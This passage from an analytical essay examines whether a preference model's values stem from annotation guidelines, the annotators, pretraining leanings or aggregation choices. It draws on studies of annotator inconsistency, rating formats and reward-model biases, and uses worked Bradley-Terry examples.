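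A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 favor neither answer, and every principle favored neither answer in more than half of the pairs. GPT-4o's verdicts are sometimes odd, too. When a user remarked that some people will always be rich and others poor, one answer included a question about whether social hierarchy is really inevitable. GPT-4o judged that this answer better followed the principle against giving professional advice, although neither answer contained any. This pair counted as a conflict because five other principles favored the other answer, but if those five had favored neither, the verdict on professional advice would have counted as a consensus by itself.

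Other models came closer to GPT-4o's verdicts than the human annotators did. When Buyl and colleagues simply asked models which answer was better, arbitrariness on Anthropic's data was 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o scored 0.65%, but the researchers acknowledge that it was compared with its own judgments. The low scores for the other two could mean that they apply the principles well, or that language models judge in some of the same ways.

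Razeghi's (2026) commentary on this work, *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, suggests that annotators who go against a consensus are misreading or ignoring the text of the principles, but these annotators had no such text. Razeghi's broader argument is more convincing: when principles conflict or don't apply, something else must settle the choice, whether it's the annotator, a tie-breaking rule or the way the developer combines votes.

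A fairer test would give annotators the 21 principles before they choose and measure whether arbitrariness falls. Annotators could also record which principle decided each case, but *Let Guidelines Guide You* warns that they may pick a label first and then look for a guideline to match, so their stated reasons wouldn't be fully reliable either.

The measures are more useful for comparing sets of choices, because the comparison depends less on whether the principles are the right ones. PKU's annotators judged separately which answer was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking of principles implied by the helpfulness verdicts ordered about 26% of the pairs of principles differently from the ranking implied by general preferences, and the ranking implied by the safety verdicts ordered 32% differently. So the values one would infer from this dataset depend considerably on which question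 one looks at.

Buyl and colleagues also compared the annotators with two preference models trained on Anthropic's data. The models' rankings differed from the annotators' on only 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles, so a preference model can learn priorities that nobody wrote down. The chatbots trained with those preference models didn't seem to learn them. Their rankings differed from the annotators' on 71% and 44% of the pairs, about as much as before training (69% and 39%). However, the researchers tested the chatbots by asking them to choose between answers, while the training had rewarded them for writing better ones, so their writing could have improved without changing their results on this test.

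### Answers that may not express a preference

Annotators may also give answers that reflect neither the guidelines nor any settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues base this argument on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Many people seem to have had no opinion and to have answered because they were asked.

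Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important, and from errors such as misreading the task. A genuine preference should stay much the same when the question is repeated or slightly reworded.

They looked for repeated judgments in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. When the same annotator scored nearly identical exchanges, 136 of 683 pairs of scores (20%) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

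In 44 of these cases, the request and answer were identical. The researchers classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors, and only one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these counts don't estimate how common each type is in preference data. The classification also depends on their view of which exchanges people can have opinions about, and an annotator might well have been charmed by a chatbot's greeting at first and bored by it later.

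Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset was *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues' collection of harm ratings for chatbot requests. Ghafouri's team identified three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. An annotator's two ratings were within 15 points about 71% of the time, but they differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

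The less consistent half of the annotators were also more lenient, rating requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators raised the average harm rating. For 18.6% of requests, it also flipped the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

That figure shows how much a safety dataset can depend on whom the developers exclude, but it doesn't show that the new labels are better. An annotator who gives every request 100 points is strict but perfectly consistent. People who use the middle of the scale can contradict themselves more easily, so removing inconsistent annotators may partly mean removing moderate ones. Removing the same number of people at random would also flip some close majorities, especially with few annotators per request, so inconsistency can't account for the whole 18.6%.

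The finding is also not direct evidence about preference models. *PluriHarms* annotators rated requests, not AI answers, and choosing between two answers may be easier than putting a number on harm. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality, on which people probably have stable preferences. They also say it remains open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves a preference model.

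Developers couldn't easily avoid this inconsistency by recruiting different people, because annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, since they remained among people who had passed attention checks.

### Different questions about the same AI answers

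A few experiments come closer to a fixed-pool test by keeping the AI's output the same and changing the question annotators answer about it. In one, part of the Sparrow project, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations in which annotators had tried to provoke harmful statements. Other annotators then judged every conversation against each specific harm rule and against one general rule: "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". Two people independently judged each rule.

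The researchers combined the answers about specific rules into a single verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any of them. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 for this combined verdict and 0.37 for the general rule. The 95% intervals (0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46) do not quite overlap, so the difference is probably real. Röttger and colleagues also found that detailed guidelines raise agreement, but their gain was much larger. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the combined verdict draws on answers to many questions and the general one on a single answer.

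The specific rules also missed some harms, all involving misinformation or dangerous information, in at least 19 (about 3%) of the conversations where annotators tried to break the general rule. Asking annotators only about the specific rules would have produced better agreement, but those conversations would have been recorded as harmless.

Listing a rule in the instructions also had less effect than asking about it directly. Annotators trying to break the general rule could see all the specific rules as examples, but they were much less likely to get the chatbot to offer financial advice than annotators whose task was to break that particular rule. So readers of a dataset's complete guidelines can't necessarily tell which rules the annotators had in mind.

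The wording of a preference question can affect people's choices even when they are given no rules. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared short sequences of an AI agent's actions, and only the question varied. One version encouraged them to judge by the reward the agent collected during the sequence, another by how far its decisions fell short of the best available, and a control version did neither. The version about collected reward shifted people's choices slightly in the intended direction. The experiment didn't involve chatbot answers, where it's less obvious what a neutral question would be.

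The way annotators record their preferences may have a larger effect. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with rankings. Annotators either scored each chatbot answer separately from 1 to 7, or saw two answers to the same request and chose the better one or called them equal. In both cases, they were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgment. The researchers then converted the ratings into rankings, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and checked whether the two methods gave the same result.

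The two methods gave different results for 58% of the 500 pairs judged by people and 59.4% of the about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5. Two random picks from the three possible results would differ 67% of the time.

But the 58% includes cases where someone rated both answers 6 and then narrowly preferred one in a direct comparison, so it doesn't mean that most preferences reversed. Such ties must have been common, since about 80% of ratings were above 4 and people gave many answers a perfect 7. Annotators also judged the pairs with conflicting results to be closer in quality than the pairs with matching results.

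Some of the disagreement would have occurred even if the method had stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rankings with the majority ranking of three other people, and the two agreed only 62.7% of the time, even counting a half match when only one side called the answers equal.

Annotators may still have judged by different standards. Bansal and colleagues report that annotators tended to give higher ratings to answers packed with information, but to favor accuracy when they compared two answers directly. If so, a developer who switches from ratings to comparisons changes what the preference model rewards without changing the criteria in the guidelines.

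To see whether this affected a chatbot's answers, the researchers trained one preference model on ratings and another on rankings, then had each pick the best of several answers from the same chatbot. When people judged the results by ranking, the model trained on rankings improved the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the improvements were 4 and 5 points, so the ranking model no longer had an advantage. Both preference models learned from GPT-3.5's labels because the human dataset was too small for training. The experiment shows that the labeling method can affect a chatbot's answers, but not how large the effect would be with human annotators.

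## Attributing a preference model's values to guidelines or to annotators

A preference model's values come from the guidelines to the extent that the model would score answers differently if the same annotators had been given different guidelines, and from the annotators to the extent that it would do so if different people had been given the same guidelines. Both can be true of one model, and even of one pair of answers.

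Attributing a model's values to its guidelines or to its annotators also requires specifying the alternative guidelines or annotators. "Different guidelines" might mean one reworded sentence or the opposite policy, and "different annotators" might mean another hundred people from the same website or a hundred people from another country. Some of these changes could affect the model's values while others don't.

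Researchers have changed the question and the annotators in separate studies, though not with preference models. Balagopalan and colleagues changed the question and found that the resulting classifiers produced different judgments. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, changed the annotators. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender, and gave everyone the same definitions of toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then trained copies of seven language models directly on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from each group they compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers.

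Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. These effects are real but modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between the models trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's.

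In all three comparisons, the group that rated the original answers more harshly produced the model with the better score. But the scores partly reflect how GPT-4o-mini rates toxicity or emotional awareness, and its ratings matched human experts' judgments 85% of the time. Because everyone read the same definitions, the experiment also can't show whether rewriting them would have mattered more than changing the group.

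### A comparison with a rule and one without

Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around shows how rules and personal opinions end up in the scores. If a share $p$ of annotators choose answer A over answer B, the fitted score difference is:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A hypothetical developer's guidelines forbid giving out private addresses. In one comparison, a user asks where a neighbor has moved. Answer A declines to say, and answer B gives the address. The guidelines therefore favor A, and 94% of annotators choose it. The fitted difference between the preference model's scores for A and B is ln(0.94/0.06), or about 2.75.

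In another comparison, a user can't decide whether to move home to look after a parent or stay in a promising job. Answer A puts more weight on family and answer B on the career. No rule applies, and the annotators split 60 to 40 in favor of A, so the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the pool changes so that 60% favor B, the difference becomes −0.41 and B scores higher.

| | Address (a rule applies) | Family or career (no rule) |
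|---|---|---|
| Original guidelines and pool | 2.75 | 0.41 |
| Opposite rule on addresses, same pool | −2.75 | 0.41 |
| Same guidelines, pool reversed | 2.75 | −0.41 |

Testing this model only on questions about addresses will show that its values come entirely from the guidelines, while testing it only on questions about family and career will show that they come entirely from the annotators. Both results are correct for the questions tested, but neither describes the model as a whole.

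The table assumes that both kinds of annotator follow the rule on addresses equally well. If career-minded people were more willing to give out an address, reversing the pool would change the score in that column too. The table also assumes that the model can fit each comparison separately, which real preference models can't do.

### Why one percentage is not enough

Even in this simple example, the percentage of a model's values attributed to guidelines or to annotators depends on the test comparisons and on how the effects are measured. Suppose half the comparisons are like the one about addresses and half are like the one about family. Switching to the opposite rule changes the winner in one half, and reversing the annotator pool changes it in the other, so the split is 50 to 50 if we count changed winners. If we divide up the variance in the score differences instead, the guidelines account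 for 98%, because 2.75 squared is so much larger than 0.41 squared. They would account for 71% even if only one comparison in twenty involved a rule.

A worse problem arises when the two causes interact, as they did in the earlier example where detailed rules shrank the gap between two groups of annotators. Say the developer considers adding a rule that answers should put family first, and 94% of either pool would comply:

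| Family or career | Original pool | Reversed pool |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| Family-first rule | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Switching from the reversed pool with no rule to the original pool with the rule raises the score difference by 3.16. If the pool changes first, it contributes 0.81 and the rule adds the remaining 2.35, so the annotators account for 26% of the change. If the rule changes first, it contributes the whole 3.16 and the annotators account for none of it. The annotators' share therefore depends on the order of the changes, even though the start and end are the same. Averaging the two orders would give 13%, but averaging is a convention, so that figure would not be a finding about the model.

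Biologists have had the same argument about genes and environments. *Diversity and its causes* recounts that the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to using heritability figures to explain differences in IQ scores between Black and white people. The share of a trait's variance assigned to genes depends on the genotypes and environments in the sample, so the figure doesn't carry over to another population. Likewise, in the table above, annotators explain all the variance among projects without the rule and none of the variance among projects with it. A survey of many projects would give a figure in between, depending on how many of them had the rule.

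A more useful report would show separately how much the preference model's scores on a stated set of comparisons change when the developer replaces the guidelines, and how much they change under each set of guidelines when the developer replaces the annotator pool.

### Between the labels and the deployed model

The labeling experiments measured what people chose under different instructions. Several steps separate those choices from the behavior of a public chatbot, and each step can strengthen, weaken or hide the effects of the instructions.

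Hiring can make it hard to tell whether a model's values came from the guidelines or the annotators. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers. If a company rewrites its guidelines and then screens new annotators against them, both change together, and comparing the old and new models can't separate their effects. Screening can also make annotators' shared taste look like a written rule. Annotators whom the company picked for their judgment might split 90 to 10 on the family question even if the guidelines don't mention it.

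Majority voting can have a similar effect. If five annotators from the original pool vote on each family-or-career comparison, the family answer wins about 68% of the comparisons, and the fitted score difference rises from 0.41 to 0.77. With panels of 25, it wins about 85% and the difference is 1.70. The annotators' opinions haven't changed, so a large score difference doesn't prove that a guideline produced it.

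Ali and colleagues tested several ways of combining the same people's ratings. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.229 when they averaged the ratings for each answer, and by 0.158 when they took the majority. The choice between keeping all ratings and taking a majority mattered more than twice as much as the choice between women's and men's ratings. Keeping every rating gives the model more examples to learn from, but averaging did almost as well without the extra examples. Keeping only unanimous ratings reduced toxicity by just 0.039, probably because people had disagreed about some 85% of the answers, which left few examples. The developer decides how to combine the ratings after the annotators have finished, and this decision may not appear in the guidelines.

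Pooling everyone's choices also favors the larger group. *PAFO* (2026) proposes a method for fitting preference models to different groups of users. It starts from the observation that a model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences, so it trains that model further on each minority group's choices. Without such a step, replacing a small minority in the pool will rarely change which answer wins, even if its members' views differ sharply from everyone else's. A test that replaced only them could wrongly suggest that annotators don't matter.

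### Generalizing from the labeled pairs

A preference model usually sees the labels but not the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* points out that nothing then forces the model to learn the rule instead of a shortcut. If the answers that protect people's addresses are mostly short refusals, the model may learn to favor short refusals. The rule on addresses would then change how the model scores answers about recipes, which the rule was never meant to cover. A rule that applies to only a handful of comparisons in 100,000 may have almost no effect on the model.

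Generalization can also remove some of the annotators' mistakes. On the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, Buyl and colleagues found that preference models went against a consensus of the principles in 21 to 23% of cases, compared with 29% for the annotators. On the PKU data, the models did about as well as the annotators or slightly worse. Models learn a leaning that many annotators share more easily than a mistake one person makes once, so their scores probably contain less individual inconsistency than the labels, but no less of the annotators' shared opinions.

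### Values from before the labeling

Developers usually build a preference model from a language model already trained on huge amounts of text, and the preference model inherits leanings from it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how ten leading preference models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favored words about love, family and friendship.

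These ten models had learned from various datasets, so the team also trained its own from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. In training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, and even that wasn't enough for Qwen, a third family of models.

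The annotators and their instructions were the same for both models in these experiments, so neither can explain the difference. A preference model's values therefore have at least one source besides guidelines and annotators. In the family-or-career example, a preference model built on Gemma might lean toward family before it is trained on any labels. The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, and the word a model scores highest may not predict how it scores a page of advice. But the underlying difference between Llama and Gemma tended to grow with the size of the language model, so it isn't limited to small models.

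The chatbot that the developer finally trains has leanings of its own as well. In the standard mathematical account, which Christian and colleagues set out, training on a preference model changes the odds that the chatbot gives answer A and not answer B as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\beta (r_A - r_B)}$$

Here β sets how strongly the training follows the scores and how far it lets the chatbot move from its starting point. If the chatbot originally gave both answers equally often, the score difference of 0.41 leads it to put family first 60% of the time when β is 1, matching the annotator pool. When β is 5, it does so 88% of the time, and when β is 10, 98%. A modest majority among the annotators can therefore become nearly uniform behavior. The result also depends on the chatbot's original behavior. If it favored the career answer nine to one, the same preference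 model with β at 1 leads it to put family first only about 14% of the time.

Much of a chatbot's starting point comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers before any training on preferences. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on eleven topics and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on one collection of conversations made its answers on immigration more neutral by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Fine-tuning the same model on another collection made its answers more supportive of immigration by 15 points.

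Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the preference stage rarely changes the stances a model has already learned, but their own figures include exceptions. With a popular preference dataset, one training method moved answers on climate change 27 points toward support, another moved them 20, and a third moved them only 1.

They attribute the weak effects to common preference datasets, in which the chosen and rejected answers mostly take the same stance. If both answers support immigration, annotators can't express a view on immigration by choosing between them, and a guideline on the subject can't affect the choice. When the researchers built pairs of answers with opposing stances, preference training did change the models' values. Whoever selects the answers for comparison therefore limits how much guidelines or annotators can influence those values.

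All of this evidence also depends on who took part. Ali's participants lived in two rich countries, and most of the hate-speech experiments recruited from online marketplaces in the United States or Britain. A rule that 94% of annotators in one pool follow might confuse or offend those in another.

### Do principles always need interpretation?

Razeghi offers a more philosophical reason to doubt that values can come from guidelines alone, drawing on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. On this view, a principle can be perfectly clear and still not determine what to do, because somebody must decide which facts of the case matter, how broadly to read the words and how much weight to give competing principles. Readers bring their own language and history to those decisions. Adding more rules doesn't remove the problem, since the new rules need interpretation too.

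If Razeghi is right, even the rule on addresses depends on annotators. An annotator has to decide that a neighbor's new home is private, and that a street name without a house number counts as an address. But annotators who speak the same language and live in similar societies may interpret a rule in nearly the same way, so replacing one with another may not change the labels. The guidelines can then account for a score in the counterfactual sense, even though every label required interpretation. Attribution depends on how much interpretations vary between the annotator pools being compared, and only an experiment can measure that.

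Razeghi's argument also implies that tests with fixed answers can miss part of how a chatbot applies a principle. Most tests present a model with two ready-made answers, but a deployed chatbot writes its own, and may ask a clarifying question, refuse, or offer something in between. Razeghi gives a mathematical bound on the resulting error. Roughly, if 30% of a chatbot's answers are of a kind that never appears in the test, and the rest match the test exactly, the true failure rate could differ from the measured one by up to 30 percentage points. A preference model's scores on fixed pairs are still a fair test of the preference model, but a weaker test of the chatbot.

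### Who answers for the result

Knowing what caused a score doesn't settle who is responsible for it. In the family example, the annotators' opinions decided the matter, but only because the developer recruited those annotators and didn't write a rule. Coyne argues that responsibility depends on what the developer wanted annotators for, and distinguishes three roles:

- *Extension.* Annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers may freely overrule them.
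- *Evidence.* Annotators tell the designers something they didn't know, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. Designers who ignore such evidence without a good reason are being irrational.
- *Authority.* Annotators decide on behalf of the public, much like a small legislature. Their decision gives the designers a reason to comply even if the designers think it's wrong.

Authority is the most demanding role. A single crowdworker has no standing to decide for everyone else, so Coyne requires a random or representative group, and the company must agree to be bound by the group's decisions. He argues that a company can be subject to people it pays, just as governments set up independent agencies and then don't interfere with them.

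The annotators' role determines how to interpret the counterfactual test. If annotators only extend the designers' judgment, a score that changes with the pool is a defect, because the designers' views haven't changed. If they supply evidence about facts, the score should change only when the new pool is better or worse informed. If they represent a community or exercise authority, the score should change when the pool comes from a different public, because the model is supposed to represent those people.

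Under extension, the company keeps full responsibility for what the model does. Under the other roles, annotators take on some of it, because the company had reason not to interfere. Coyne sees this as an argument for extension, which at least ensures that somebody can be held to account. But it also leaves decisions affecting the public to a few designers.

Existing projects often mix the roles. Coyne notes that Anthropic relied on its annotators' own judgment but diluted it by running a chat channel for discussing hard cases. OpenAI instructed annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whether to use the company's standards, the community's or their own. He suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. He considers combining the extension and authority roles inconsistent, because selecting and correcting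 annotators removes the independence that their authority depends on.

Coyne proposes collecting different kinds of judgment separately. The company can decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because that is a matter of style and the company owns the product. A question about a drug dose calls for evidence about the facts, and a question about offensive song lyrics calls for evidence about community standards. A representative group should decide whether the chatbot takes a position on a disputed election. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide what happens when the separate judgments conflict. Coyne accepts this and says the same three roles are available for that decision.

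### A study that would settle more

Coyne also calls for experiments on how instructions affect the way annotators approach their task. A crossed study could test this and check whether the effects carry over to the preference model.

The researchers would write two sets of guidelines that give opposite instructions on some matters, such as whether to offer investment advice, and leave others open. They would recruit two pools of annotators who differ on the matters left open, without screening anyone for agreement with the guidelines. They would randomly assign half of each pool to each set of guidelines. Everyone would judge the same pairs of answers, which would have to include answers that differ in the values at stake.

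That gives four combinations of guidelines and pool. For each, the researchers would train a preference model on the individual votes, using the same initial language model and settings. They shouldn't train one model on everybody's votes and then adapt it to each combination, as *PAFO* does for minority groups, because each model would then start with the other annotators' preferences. They would test all four models on new comparisons. Before seeing any results, independent readers would sort these comparisons into those the guidelines settle and those they leave open.

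If the simple example is right, changing the guidelines will reverse the scores on comparisons the guidelines settle, and changing the annotator pool will reverse some scores on comparisons they leave open. Other results would be more interesting. If new guidelines also change the scores on open comparisons, the models have generalized the rules beyond their intended scope. If a new pool changes the scores on settled comparisons, the two groups of annotators must differ in how closely they follow the rules or how they interpret them.

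The researchers would need to measure how much the scores vary by chance, which they could do by dividing the annotators in each combination into several random subgroups and training a model on each. Otherwise, they might mistake the quirks of a few people or of one training run for the effect of a pool. They should also repeat the study with a second language model as the starting point. With 200 annotators in each combination and 100 comparisons per person, each preference model would learn from 20,000 choices, far fewer than Christian and colleagues needed to overcome inherited leanings. Those leanings are the same in all four models, so they mostly cancel out in comparisons between them, but they could still make both effects look smaller than they would with more data.

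Finally, the researchers could use each preference model to train a chatbot and examine its answers. This would be the most expensive step, and the only one that bears directly on what users see.

### Recording which rule applied

*Let Guidelines Guide You* proposes a cheaper improvement called guideline-centered annotation, in which annotators record the rule behind each label. In ordinary prescriptive labeling, an annotator reads a post such as "Women are pigs" and marks it as sexist. In the new method, the annotator instead selects the guidelines that fit the post, and a fixed table converts each one into a label. Annotators never see the table or the list of labels, so they can't choose a label first and justify it afterwards.

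This lets researchers check whether annotators agree on the reasons as well as the labels. Projects that disagree about whether a certain kind of insult is hate speech can also reuse the same annotations, each applying its own table. However, the paper argues for this approach without testing it experimentally, and annotators may well guess that a guideline about insulting women leads to the label "sexist".

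The method would need some changes for preference data, because two answers can each follow a different rule. Annotators could record which answer better follows each rule, or that no rule separates them and they used their own judgment. The developer would then apply a fixed order of priority to pick the winner. The developer could also test a new order without hiring anyone, and count how often annotators used their own judgment. The records would still miss the latitude annotators have in interpreting a rule, which can lead two of them to cite the same rule for opposite answers.

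Most published work doesn't come close to this level of detail. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main computational linguistics venues. The shares of tasks for which papers gave various details were:

| Detail | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
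| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

For about two thirds of the tasks, readers can't examine the guidelines. They usually learn something about the annotators, but often little more than where they came from and whether they were experts. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech, where the guidelines and the annotators matter most, didn't report on them systematically better than other papers did.

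A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted these details. Its answers matched a carefully checked sample about as well as human readers agreed with each other. Whether guidelines were available was one of the harder questions for people to judge, so that figure is less certain than some of the others. The true rates may be even lower, because the researchers searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, and such papers probably describe their annotation more fully.

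Reporting improved over the period, but more slowly after 2022, when the field introduced a checklist of annotation questions for authors. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output gave fewer details than papers that used them to create a dataset.
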